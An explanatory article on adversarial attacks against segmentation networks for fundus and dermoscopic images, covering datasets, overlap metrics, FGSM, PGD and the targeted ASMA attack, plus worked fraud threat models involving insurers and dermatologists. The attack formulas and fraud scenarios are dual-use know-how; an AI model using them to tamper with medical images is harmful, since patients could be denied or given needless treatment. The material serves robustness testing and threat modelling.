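# Adversarial vulnerability of segmentation models for retinal fundus and skin-lesion images, and what it means for clinical use

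## What the models measure, and what an adversarial example is

Medical image segmentation means marking which pixels of an image belong to a structure of interest. Two long-standing test cases are fundus photographs, which are colour pictures of the back of the eye, and dermoscopic photographs, which are magnified pictures of moles and other skin lesions. In both, a neural network outputs a segmentation mask, which gives every pixel a class label (disc, cup or background in the eye, lesion or background on the skin). Software or a clinician then takes measurements from the mask. As with other image models, someone who computes the right pattern of tiny pixel changes, called a perturbation, can make the network output a badly wrong mask for a picture that looks the same. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

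### The optic disc and cup

Glaucoma is a group of diseases in which the optic nerve slowly degenerates and the patient loses parts of the visual field, often without noticing until the loss is extensive. In *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection*, Oladele, Alimi and Olugbara (2026) estimate that 76 million people had glaucoma in 2020 and expect the number to reach 112 million by 2040.

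In a fundus photograph, the optic disc is the pale, roughly round area where the nerve fibres leave the eye. The optic cup is the brighter hollow at its centre, and the rim is the ring of nerve tissue between the edges of the cup and disc. As fibres die, the rim thins and the cup widens. The usual measure of this is the vertical cup-to-disc ratio, which is the height of the cup divided by the height of the disc. *Nested Radially Monotone Polar Occupancy Estimation* (Goperma, Basnet and Zhao, 2026) describes this ratio and the thickness of the rim at each angle as the main markers for screening and for following a patient over time.

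Software calculates the vertical cup-to-disc ratio from the masks. It finds the highest and lowest rows that contain a cup pixel, does the same for the disc, and divides the cup's height by the disc's. A cup 60 rows tall in a disc 120 rows tall gives 0.5. Some systems pass such numbers directly to another model. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026), one network finds the disc on the whole photograph and then outlines the disc and cup in a close crop. A classifier then uses nine measurements from those masks, including vertical, horizontal and area ratios, to help separate eyes with glaucoma from healthy and short-sighted eyes.

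The ratio alone can't establish a diagnosis, because healthy discs vary a good deal in size and shape. Oladele and colleagues stress that a fundus model flags patients who may have glaucoma, and a clinician then examines them with eye-pressure readings, visual-field tests and cross-sectional scans of the retina. They also point out that a model can classify a photograph as glaucomatous without segmenting it. The masks add a measurement that a clinician can check against the photograph.

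### The border of a skin lesion

A dermoscope is a magnifier that uses polarised light or an immersion fluid to reduce surface glare, making structures below the skin surface visible. It is mainly used to detect melanoma early. *PEFT-MedSAM* (Channa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites five-year survival above 99% when the cancer is early and localised, and about 25% once it has spread to distant organs.

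Dermatologists often assess lesions using the ABCD rule: asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation and diameter. Three of the four depend directly on the outline. One can measure asymmetry by folding the lesion mask along an axis and counting the pixels that don't overlap, and border irregularity by comparing the length of the outline with the area inside it. The longest distance between two border pixels gives the diameter, but converting it to millimetres requires knowing the magnification. Colour comes from the photograph, but the mask determines which pixels count as lesion. The true border is often blurred, and experts disagree about where it runs.

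### From image to mask

Most experiments on these two tasks use the U-Net architecture, which Olaf Ronneberger and colleagues published in 2015, or a variant of it. Channa and colleagues train a typical U-Net, with 31 million adjustable weights, as their baseline.

The first half of the network, the encoder, takes a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels and applies convolutions, which are small weighted sums over neighbouring pixels, to produce stacks of feature maps. Between sets of convolutions, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 square, halving the width and height. After four pooling steps, the grid has shrunk to 16 × 16 positions and the number of feature maps has grown from 64 to 1,024. Each position now summarises a large patch of the image, which helps to classify the patch as lesion or skin but is far too coarse for drawing a border. The second half, the decoder,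 doubles the resolution four times to return to 256 × 256. Skip connections carry the encoder's feature maps to the decoder at each matching resolution, restoring the precise edge positions lost in pooling.

The last layer turns the features at each pixel into scores. *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) writes the output for M classes as an M × H × W array of scores, where H and W are the image's height and width. The mask assigns each pixel its highest-scoring class. With only two classes, one probability per pixel and a cut-off at 0.5 give the same result. In both cases, the mask doesn't show how close the scores were. A pixel with scores of 0.51 for lesion and 0.49 for background looks the same in the mask as one with 0.99 and 0.01, but a much smaller change in scores would flip the first pixel.

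### The public datasets

Most of the evidence comes from four image collections. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs the challenges that nearly everyone uses for skin lesions, and *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* gives the counts for the 2018 edition. For the retina, *Optic Disc Segmentation in Fundus Images* (Barkana, 2026) lists sizes and cameras, and *FunduSegmenter* (Zhao, Mookiah and Trucco, 2025) records who drew the reference masks.

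| Dataset | Photographs | Reference masks |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2018, Task 1 | 2,594 dermoscopic images for training, 100 for validation, 1,000 for testing | Lesion border |
| RIM-ONE | 159 retinal images in release r3; 485 in the later DL release | Disc and cup; in r3, the average of five annotators |
| DRISHTI-GS | 101 retinal images, 50 for training and 51 for testing | Disc and cup; the area on which three of four glaucoma experts agree |
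| REFUGE | 1,200 retinal images from two cameras, 120 of them from glaucoma patients | Disc and cup; majority vote of seven specialists |

These are small numbers by the standards of machine learning. A test set of 51 eyes leaves room for a fair amount of luck.

### Scoring a mask

Three scores are common. Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels with the right label. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two masks share, divided by the area they cover together. Dice is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two masks' areas.

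Pixel accuracy is the easiest measure to understand, but it is also the most likely to mislead, because most of the picture is background. For example, an image of 10,000 pixels might have a true lesion of 800 pixels and a predicted lesion of 800 pixels, with 512 pixels in common. Each mask then has 288 pixels that the other lacks, so 576 labels are wrong and pixel accuracy is 94%. The two masks together cover 1,088 pixels, so the IoU is 512/1,088, or 0.47. Dice is 1,024/1,600, or 0.64. A network that found no lesion would still reach 92% pixel accuracy on this image, with an IoU of zero.

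Ozbulak and colleagues built the first attack that makes such models output a mask chosen by the attacker. They report these same averages, 94% pixel accuracy and 47% IoU, for a preliminary version of their method on glaucoma images.

Dice and IoU rank any two predictions for the same image in the same order, since Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). But Dice is higher for any partial overlap. For example, a Dice of 0.80 is equivalent to an IoU of 0.67. A Dice score in one paper can therefore be higher than an IoU in another just because the papers use different metrics.

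### How accurate the models are on unaltered images

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 adapts foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge image collections and then fitted to a particular task with little labelled data. FunduSegmenter, the model of Zhao and colleagues, builds on RETFound, whose fundus version was trained on 904,170 photographs. It reaches a Dice score of 97.3% for the disc and 90.9% for the cup on DRISHTI-GS, and 95.8% and 84.8% on RIM-ONE r3. The cup is consistently harder to segment because it has no crisp edge. *Quasi-multimodal-based pathophysiological feature learning for retinal disease diagnosis* (2026) attributes the difficulty mainly to the blood vessels that cross the cup.

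FunduSegmenter, which is built on a foundation model, averages 90.5% across all its test sets, against 82.9% for nnU-Net, a U-Net that configures its own settings. Nearly all of that gap comes from one collection with 25 test photographs, on which nnU-Net scored 18%. Without that collection, both models average 92.2%.

Even without an attack, a model's accuracy can fall sharply on images from a different camera and clinic. Goperma and colleagues trained a plain U-Net that scored 0.96 for the disc and 0.89 for the cup on its own test set. On 64 RIM-ONE photographs from equipment and patients absent from its training data, the scores fell to 0.57 and 0.52, and the average error in the vertical cup-to-disc ratio rose from 0.048 to 0.178. Their own model, which cannot output a cup that extends outside the disc, scored 0.91 and 0.81 on the same photographs. To tell how much error an attack causes,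 testers first need to measure the model's error on ordinary images from the intended clinic.

For skin lesions, the usual starting point is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta AI trained on more than a billion masks of everyday scenes. SAM needs a prompt, such as a point or a box, that indicates which object to outline. It does poorly on dermoscopic images without adaptation. Wang, Li and Lan (2026), in *CVP-BAA*, measured a Dice score of 49.8% on ISIC 2018 with a single point as the prompt. Their adapted version reached 90.4%, and an ordinary U-Net reached 88.0% in the same comparison.

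Channa and colleagues report a higher score, 94.1%, but they drew each prompt box around the true mask, which gave their model the lesion's approximate position and size. In *Slice-based YOLO-SAM hybrid prompting framework for automatic medical image segmentation*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) report 94.8% with boxes from an automatic detector. They used their own split of the ISIC images and warn against comparing their score with those from other splits. The U-Net baselines support this warning, because the same basic architecture scores 87.2%, 88.0% and 91.2% in these three papers. That range is wider than the margin by which either Wang's model or Liu's beats its own baseline.

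*Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) compared a U-Net, another convolutional network and a foundation model. It found similar patterns across diseases in all three, which suggests that the lesion matters more than the model family. At least in accuracy, a well-trained U-Net is still close to the best models, so the attack experiments on plain U-Nets, which make up much of the literature, do not concern an obsolete design.

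### How a perturbation is computed

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, a number that grows with the disagreement between the network's output and the correct answer. It uses the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. The gradient can also be calculated for the pixels while the weights stay fixed. It then shows, for each colour value in the image, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would make the mask worse.

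Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, define an adversarial example as an image plus a perturbation that makes the model wrong while the distance from the original stays within a bound, ε. Write x for the image, y for the correct mask, f(x) for the network's output and L for the loss. The one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is then

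x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the sign function reduces each of its components to +1 or −1. Every colour value therefore moves by the maximum allowed amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss.

One large step relies on the gradient at the starting point, and that gradient may be a poor guide further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

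xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

Π is the projection, which moves any value more than ε from its original back to that limit. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, five upward steps would put a value 10/255 above its original level, and the projection returns it to 8/255 above. In practice, the attacker also keeps every value within the range that an image file can hold. The method is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss.

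Dong and colleagues recount an explanation from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues for why such small changes matter. Networks behave almost linearly over short distances, and in a linear model many small effects add up. For example, a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 values. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of them, with weights of equal size and mixed sign. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel out, but changes whose signs match the weights all push the score the same way. They move it about 443 times (the square root of 196,608) as far as a typical random pattern of the same strength. This is why a model can tolerate camera noise and still fail on a fainter pattern computed to mislead it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offer another explanation, that the perturbations exploit real regularities in the training data that are useful for prediction but fragile. The two explanations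 are compatible, and neither provides an easy fix.

### Size, aim and access

Two distances describe how large a perturbation is. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, and ε, the attack budget, is normally a cap on it. Ordinary image files store each colour in 256 levels, so a budget of 1/255 allows a change of one level and 8/255 allows eight. L2 measures the total change as the square root of the summed squared changes, so it grows with the size of the image. Changing every value by 1/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7 for a 256 × 256 colour image and 3.5 for a 512 × 512 one. Interpreting an L2 figure therefore requires the image size and the pixel scale, since some papers use values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255.

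The formulas above describe an untargeted attack, in which the attacker tries to make the mask as wrong as possible. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model output a chosen wrong mask, called the target mask. To do this with PGD, the attacker replaces y with the target mask and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the output moves towards the target. Success is then measured by a high IoU with the target mask rather than a low IoU with the true mask.

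Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack uses the model's weights, so the gradient formulas apply directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, computes the perturbation on it, and hopes the perturbation also works on the real model. Some papers call this "no-box" because the attacker never accesses the real model while preparing the image. In a query attack, the attacker submits images to the real model and learns from its outputs which changes help, which can take a great many submissions.

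### Why a mask is a different target from a label

An attacker has to change only one answer per image to fool a classifier, but a 256 × 256 segmentation mask contains 65,536 labels. To swap one mask for another, a single perturbation has to flip every label on which the two differ and keep the rest unchanged. In the 10,000-pixel example above, it has to flip 576 labels and preserve 9,424. Each image pixel also affects the scores of many neighbouring pixels, so a change that flips one label may flip others. Ozbulak and colleagues note that because so many pixels contribute to the gradient at once, the size of each step is harder to tune than in an attack on a classifier.

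An attacker may not need to change the whole mask, so segmentation models are not necessarily safer. Moving the upper edge of the cup by a few rows changes the vertical cup-to-disc ratio, and most of the 65,536 pixel labels can stay correct.

A test of a segmentation model has to set in advance how much lost overlap, or how large an error in the measurement, counts as a successful attack. The textbook condition that the output "differs from the correct answer" is enough for a classifier, whose label is either right or wrong. But a predicted mask almost never matches the reference exactly, even on a clean image, so it meets that condition before any attack begins.

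## Deciding what to test for: who could alter an image, where and why

A threat model states what an attacker wants, what they know about the system and what they can change. Without one, a clinic can learn very little from a result such as "IoU fell to 0.2 at ε = 8/255", because nobody has specified who would make that change or how they would get hold of the file. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may add any perturbation up to a fixed size. They knew of no applied work that had used those rules to secure a real system.

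One way to decide what to test for is to start from what a human observer would tolerate. Under the strictest rule, nobody can tell the altered image from the original. A looser rule only requires the content to survive, so a photograph of a patient's left eye must still show that eye. A still looser rule lets the attacker submit any picture that looks genuine, including one of another patient. If nobody looks at the pictures, the attacker can submit anything. A small ε, the limit on the size of the alteration, fits only the strictest rule. It also matters who picks the starting image, since a clinic that photographs hundreds of patients can choose borderline images.

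### The route from camera to model

A fundus photograph usually starts on a fixed camera in a clinic, and a dermoscopic one on a dermoscope attached to a camera or phone. The device exports a file to an archive. Software then sends the file to a server, which crops and resizes it, runs the network and returns a mask or a measurement. Arrangements vary, but the points of access are broadly these:

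| Stage | Who has access | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Photographer, clinician, or a patient with a phone | Angle, framing, lighting, which eye or mole appears |
| Export | Clinic staff, equipment suppliers | Pixel values, patient details, which of several photographs goes forward |
| Storage | Hospital staff, IT administrators, the archive's supplier | Any stored file, or the patient record it belongs to |
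| Network | Administrators and firms that relay images, sometimes including insurers | Files in transit, if nothing protects them |
| Cloud service | The provider's staff and hosting company; customers can only submit images | The prepared image, the model, the result |
| Report | Clinicians, records and billing staff | The measurement or its wording |

People who control the last two stages have little use for a perturbation, because they can change the result directly. A perturbation is more useful to someone who handles the image but not the result, such as a clinic that uploads photographs to an insurer's server. The changed pixels must still work after any later compression, cropping and resizing.

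Changes at the camera are harder to make precisely. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, computed a single patch that works on any photograph and digitally pasted it into fundus images. Accuracy at detecting diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's blood vessels, fell from 91.0% to 0.3%. A patch cut from an ordinary fundus image lowered it only to 78.5%. They suggest that an ophthalmologist could stick such a patch to the camera lens, which would get past any check for changes made after the file is created. But a real patch on the lens would probably be out of focus, and anyone who opened the photograph could see that something was wrong with it.

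Finlayson and colleagues also point out that medical photographs have standard positioning and exposure, so a perturbation, unlike one on a road sign, doesn't have to work from many angles. This is more true of photographs taken with a fundus camera and chin rest than of those taken with a handheld dermoscope.

An outsider could try a query attack on the cloud service. Papers have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found such attacks less effective against real cloud services than the research suggested. An attacker would face a further obstacle at a clinic if every submission had to belong to a named patient, because hundreds of nearly identical photographs of one eye would be conspicuous.

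### Motives, and how well they fit eyes and skin

Most of the proposed motives involve money. Many US dermatologists receive a fee for each procedure, and Finlayson and colleagues cite one in Florida who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. To prevent unnecessary surgery, an insurer could require that a model first classify the lesion in a dermoscopic image as needing it. A dishonest dermatologist could then perturb borderline images until the model gave that result, and a human reviewer would struggle to prove it wrong.

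Their scenario involves a classifier, but it also applies to segmentation if the insurer's rule uses the lesion's diameter or border. The laboratory report after surgery might not expose the fraud, because dermatologists often remove suspicious moles that turn out to be benign.

Billing fraud is a less plausible motive for altering glaucoma images. A clinic could make the cup look larger to justify more tests or treatment, but its eye-pressure readings and visual-field tests would have to be consistent with the altered photograph. The photograph matters more in screening, where it may be the only basis for deciding whether a patient gets an appointment.

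Insurers have the opposite incentive, which is to hide disease. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a rule that obliges an insurer to pay for eye surgery whenever a particular model confirms diabetic retinopathy. The insurer could then perturb mildly positive photographs so that the model confirms fewer cases and fewer operations follow. In glaucoma, the equivalent would be to make the optic cup measure too small. This error is more dangerous than making it measure too large, because a patient can lose sight while waiting for treatment.

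Most later discussion has concentrated on doctors. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a policy article in *Science*, mention insurers' interests but take most of their examples from the providers' side. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that this adopts the insurer's view of who the attacker is. His objection is a good reason to test these two pipelines for measurements that are too small as well as too large.

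More money is at stake in clinical trials. If a regulator accepted an algorithm's reading of images taken before and after treatment, a company could perturb the later images to show an improvement, such as an optic cup that seems to stop growing in glaucoma or a skin lesion that seems to shrink. In a randomised trial, however, altering every later image would shift the treated and untreated groups alike, so the company would need to know which patients had received the drug. Proper blinding hides that until the measurements are complete. Tampering is therefore most plausible in trials with no comparison group, or where someone has already broken the blinding.

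Sabotage is another possibility. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023), a review of attacks on eye-image models, includes deliberate misdiagnosis among the dangers. Someone who only wanted to disrupt a clinic would do more damage by deleting its files. A perturbation would suit someone who wanted to harm one patient unnoticed, but the wrong mask would have to be believable. Ozbulak and colleagues make this point about an earlier untargeted method, whose oddly shaped masks immediately reveal tampering.

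A patient might also want a particular result, such as an earlier appointment for a worrying mole. With a phone app, the patient controls both the photograph and the file, but photographing a different mole is much easier than computing a perturbation. In glaucoma care, the clinic takes the picture, so the patient normally has no access to the image.

Some people who alter inputs mean well. In a hypothetical case from the 2019 article, a doctor is certain that a patient needs a strong painkiller and words the record so that an insurer's risk model will approve it. Slee calls this a workaround, meaning an input change that corrects a model's mistake, while an attack causes one. Telling the two apart requires knowing the true answer. A dermatologist who turns the camera until the outline looks right may be causing a mistake or correcting one. Testers therefore need images with a trusted reference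 mask, and they should measure an attack's success against that mask as well as against the model's original output.

### What people have actually done

In March 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care. Four years later, Zbrzezny and Grzybowski still presented the eye-surgery scenario as hypothetical.

Manipulation of billing data, on the other hand, is common. The 2019 article describes "upcoding", in which a provider bills for a more expensive service than the one it performed. *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020*, a review of the fraud literature, includes two cases that didn't involve altering an image. In one, a claim recorded back pain for a patient who denied having any and had received only a tetanus booster. In the other, a clinic billed a routine visit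 before a vasectomy as a comprehensive examination, although the record contained no blood pressure or pulse.

Other industries show a similar pattern. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) conclude from real cases that attackers mostly use simple tactics against machine-learning systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, repeats the observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection.

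This is only moderately reassuring. A successful perturbation leaves a normal-looking photograph, and an investigator without the original has nothing to compare it with. Crude fraud is easier to discover, so it is probably overrepresented among the known cases. None of these sources gives a rate of attack on fundus or skin images, so any calculation that uses one has to rely on an assumption.

### How realistic is the threat?

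Ozbulak and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a major security flaw that could enable insurance fraud. The best argument for fixing the flaw before deployment is that fixing it afterwards would be hard. Finlayson and colleagues note that in 2013 most US hospitals still used a disease-coding system published in 1978, although its successor had been available since 1990. The switch cost large centres up to $20 million each. A vulnerable model could likewise stay in service for years. Many medical models also start from the same few public networks, which makes it easier to develop an attack using a substitute model. In the 2018 experiments, such an attack cut accuracy on fundus images to 0.01%.

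The 2019 article nevertheless argues against holding back every vulnerable model, because adequately resistant models were not expected soon, patients would lose the benefits in the meantime, and early rules might address the wrong threat. Slee replies that postponing the problem hides its cost and makes the machine look cheaper than the doctor it replaces. He is right about the cost, but a clinic can budget for safeguards without waiting for a model that nobody can fool.

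Making a model more resistant usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, and the question is how much accuracy is worth giving up. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, offer a simple way to calculate this. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by hardening the model. They assume that every attack beats the ordinary model and that none beats the hardened one, which makes only its usual errors. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even at

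z = p × A

With 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of images, the hardened model may lose at most 0.95 percentage points. If an error caused by an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary one, solving the same equation gives

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

Suppose only one image in 10,000 is an attack, but each successful attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary error. The acceptable loss of accuracy is then 0.94 points, almost the same as before. For a segmentation model, accuracy would mean the share of images whose measurement falls within an agreed tolerance. Rare attacks can justify some loss of accuracy, but only if each one does a lot of damage. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build hardened models, but they allow for exceptions where attacks are frequent or unusually damaging.

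Another view is that adversarial tests are mainly useful for measuring fragility. A change too small for a person to notice shouldn't make a model mark a healthy disc as diseased, whether or not anyone would make that change. Gilmer and colleagues point out that early work on small perturbations had no security purpose. Goodfellow and his co-authors intended the fixed limit on perturbation size as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. On this view, the test is justified even without a plausible attacker, and a model that fails at a perturbation of 1/255 has learned something other than the shape of the optic cup.

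The measurement doesn't predict everyday errors. The 2019 article stresses that adversarial noise is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. The measurement can also count a harmless change as a large one. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible but can alter many pixel values. Gilmer and colleagues add that training against small perturbations has not made models resistant to other kinds of change. A good result at a given ε is therefore weak evidence that a model will cope with a new camera or a blurred photograph, and those need separate tests.

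The most practical objection is that a person who can alter an image has easier ways to cheat. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking over a stop sign is easier than designing subtle stickers for it. In a clinic, someone could submit a photograph of another patient's mole, edit the report or bill for an examination that never took place. An attacker can also submit genuine photographs until the model makes the desired error. Gilmer and colleagues call a version of this the "test set attack". A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered images makes this attack easier.

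Finlayson and colleagues give a good reason why someone might perturb a photograph rather than swap it for another. Retinal images and skin photographs can be as distinctive as fingerprints, so software can compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones or search for the same image in other claims. A perturbed photograph passes both checks because it shows the right patient. They expect fraud to move from swapped photographs to perturbed ones once insurers begin checking identity. However, an identity check doesn't stop a dermatologist from taking ten unaltered photographs of the right mole and sending the most favourable.

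In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it had authorised the first system to diagnose from images without a clinician's input, which detects diabetic eye disease. With such a system, no clinician is there to notice that the outline doesn't match the photograph. But if nobody ever looks at the photograph, a crude edit might work as well as a subtle one. Invisible changes matter most when an automatic reader makes the decision and a person may inspect the photograph later, for example in an audit. The attacker must also be able to alter the image but not the result. These conditions are narrow, though an insurer's automatic approval system could meet all of them.

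### Two worked threat models

The two hypothetical examples below adapt the 2018 paper's scenarios to segmentation. In the first, an attacker at an insurer wants patients to get less treatment, and in the second, a dermatologist wants them to get more.

| | Glaucoma screening | Skin-lesion approval |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and access | An insurer's employee who relays clinic photographs to an independent reading service | A dermatologist who takes and uploads photographs to an insurer's service |
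| Goal | Bring the vertical cup-to-disc ratio below the referral cut-off, here 0.65 | Bring the lesion's diameter above the approval cut-off, here 6 mm |
| Knowledge | White-box, through a licensed copy of the same model | Published design only; a substitute model and a few real submissions |
| Permitted change | Pixel changes within ε; a person comparing both photographs must not see a difference | Pixel changes within ε, plus camera angle and framing; the mole must remain recognisable |
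| Success | A true referral becomes a non-referral, and the cup and disc keep believable shapes | A true refusal becomes an approval, with one believable outline |

In the glaucoma case, the limit on visible change is strict because the clinic keeps the original photograph and could compare it with the altered one. A digital signature on the file would expose even an invisible change. Al Nasim, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the Diagnosis of Medical Imaging*, warn that white-box access can be unrealistic. Here the licensed copy justifies assuming such access, but a tester without such a reason should treat white-box results as a worst case.

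If the true disc is 120 rows tall and the cup 84, the ratio is 0.70. To bring it below 0.65, the attacker has to shorten the predicted cup by seven rows, to 77. That changes the ratio by 0.058, not much more than the plain U-Net's average error of 0.048 in the tests by Goperma and colleagues. Some borderline patients will therefore cross the cut-off without an attack. The tester should start with eyes that both the reference masks and the model place above 0.65. The effect of the attack is the number of these eyes that cross the cut-off after it, minus the number that cross after random noise of the same size.

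For the skin lesion, at an assumed scale of 20 pixels per millimetre, a lesion 5 mm across spans 100 pixels, and the predicted outline must grow to more than 120 pixels, or 6 mm. The tester should use lesions that measure below 6 mm in both the reference mask and the model's output on the unaltered image. A dermatologist could also cheat without any computing, by photographing a lesion several times and submitting the image that gives the largest measurement. To compare the two methods, the tester also needs several unaltered photographs of each lesion from different angles. If choosing the best of ten photographs produces as many false approvals as the perturbation does, the insurer should deal with repeated photographs first.

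## Forcing a chosen mask: the targeted test

Both attackers described above need a particular outline, either a cup a few rows shorter or a lesion slightly wider. Most of the evidence that a perturbation can produce a chosen outline on these images comes from the Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack (ASMA), which Ozbulak and colleagues presented in 2019 at MICCAI, a medical imaging conference. ASMA takes a photograph and a target mask and changes the photograph step by step until the network outputs something close to that mask.

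### Dense Adversary Generation

ASMA was a response to an earlier method for everyday photographs, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, gave every pixel a wrong label to aim for. For each photograph they drew a random exchange of classes, so that every "dog" pixel, for instance, should become "train". Write sᵢ(k) for the network's score for class k at pixel i, yᵢ for the correct label and wᵢ for the assigned wrong one. DAG changes the image to lower

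L = Σᵢ [ sᵢ(yᵢ) − sᵢ(wᵢ) ]

At each step, the sum includes only pixels that still have their correct label. The attack scales each step so that the most-changed colour value moves by half a grey level, and it stops after 200 steps or once nearly every pixel is mislabelled.

On 736 test photographs, DAG cut one network's average IoU from 65.5% to 4.1%. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation before adding it, the IoU stayed at 65.5%, so the damage came from the arrangement of the changes, not their size.

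DAG's weakness is that the attacker doesn't control the overall shape of the mask it produces. It stops working on a pixel as soon as the label is wrong, even if the label isn't the assigned one. In one published example, a dog is labelled part train and part person. A skin-lesion mask has only two classes, so a fully successful attack would return the negative of the true mask, with healthy skin marked as lesion and the lesion marked as healthy skin. Xie and colleagues left background pixels alone in their experiments, and under that rule the lesion would vanish from the mask. Anyone who looked at either mask would know something was wrong.

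Ozbulak and colleagues slightly overstate ASMA's novelty when they describe it as the first targeted attack on segmentation to produce a convincing shape of the attacker's choice. *Intelligent image synthesis to attack a segmentation CNN using adversarial learning* (2019) summarises two earlier attacks with specified targets. Volker Fischer and colleagues made pedestrians disappear from the masks of street scenes, and Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues made a network segment one street scene as if it were another. ASMA does much the same with another patient's mask. It was new in medicine, though, and Dong and colleagues credit it as the first attempt to expose this weakness in medical segmentation.

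### Three versions of the attack

Ozbulak and colleagues built ASMA in stages and measured each one. Every version tries to find the smallest perturbation P that turns the network's output into the target mask t:

minimise ‖P‖₂ such that mask(x + P) = t

Colour values run from 0 to 1 and must stay in that range. There is no direct way to solve this for a deep network, so the attack moves in steps,

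xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + α · Pₙ

where Pₙ is the direction of step n and α is the step size.

The simplest version uses a static mask. It adds up, over all pixels, the network's score for the label that the attacker wants there, and follows the gradient of the total:

Pₙ = ∇ₓ Σᵢ sᵢ(tᵢ)

In the earlier example of a 10,000-pixel image, the attacker has to flip 576 labels and keep 9,424. All 10,000 pixels contribute to the sum, so making the network more certain about plain skin raises the total just as well as flipping a label at the border. The attack therefore wastes most of its effort changing the picture for pixels that already have the label the attacker wants.

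An adaptive mask removes those pixels from the sum:

Pₙ = ∇ₓ Σᵢ mᵢ · sᵢ(tᵢ), where mᵢ = 1 if pixel i does not yet have the label tᵢ, and 0 if it does

| Present label | Target label | Counts in the static version | Counts in the adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Lesion | Yes | No |
| Background | Lesion | Yes | Yes |
| Lesion | Background | Yes | Yes |
| Background | Background | Yes | No |

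The attack recomputes mᵢ at every step, so if flipping one pixel pushes its neighbour back to the old label, the neighbour rejoins the sum. But a pixel drops out as soon as the target label scores highest, even if only by 0.51 to 0.49, so many labels in the finished mask may be close to flipping back.

Counting fewer pixels creates a new difficulty. When only 20 of the 576 labels remain to be flipped, their combined gradient is usually much weaker than it was at the start. A small fixed α then brings the attack almost to a halt, while an α large enough to finish the job makes needlessly large changes early on. The full version of ASMA lets the step size grow as the current mask yₙ approaches the target:

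αₙ = β × IoU(t, yₙ) + τ

The constant β controls how much the step grows, and τ keeps it above zero when the two masks don't overlap. Ozbulak and colleagues set τ to 0.0000001 and tried three values of β, up to 0.00001. With that largest β, α rises nearly a hundredfold, from 0.0000001 at zero overlap to about 0.0000098 at an IoU of 0.97. These small values work because they multiply a raw gradient summed over many pixels.

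PGD avoids this tuning problem because its steps stay the same size however many pixels contribute. ASMA also lacks PGD's cap on the total change, so its formulas allow a single colour value to move anywhere within the 0-to-1 range.

### What ASMA achieved on discs and lesions

Ozbulak and colleagues trained one U-Net to outline the optic disc in glaucoma photographs and another on images from the 2016 ISIC challenge. They attacked both with full access to the weights. For each dataset they made 1,000 adversarial examples, drawing every target mask at random from the other images. They tried four step sizes for each version of the attack with a fixed α and reported the one that gave the highest average IoU. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

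| Version | Disc: IoU with target | Disc: L2 | Disc: L∞ | Lesion: IoU with target | Lesion: L2 | Lesion: L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static mask | 47% ± 18 | 4.60 ± 1.76 | 0.22 ± 0.09 | 43% ± 15 | 11.76 ± 4.11 | 0.24 ± 0.05 |
| Adaptive mask | 94% ± 7 | 2.82 ± 1.29 | 0.17 ± 0.09 | 89% ± 9 | 4.11 ± 2.23 | 0.16 ± 0.10 |
| Full ASMA | 97% ± 2 | 2.47 ± 1.05 | 0.17 ± 0.09 | 89% ± 10 | 3.88 ± 1.99 | 0.16 ± 0.09 |

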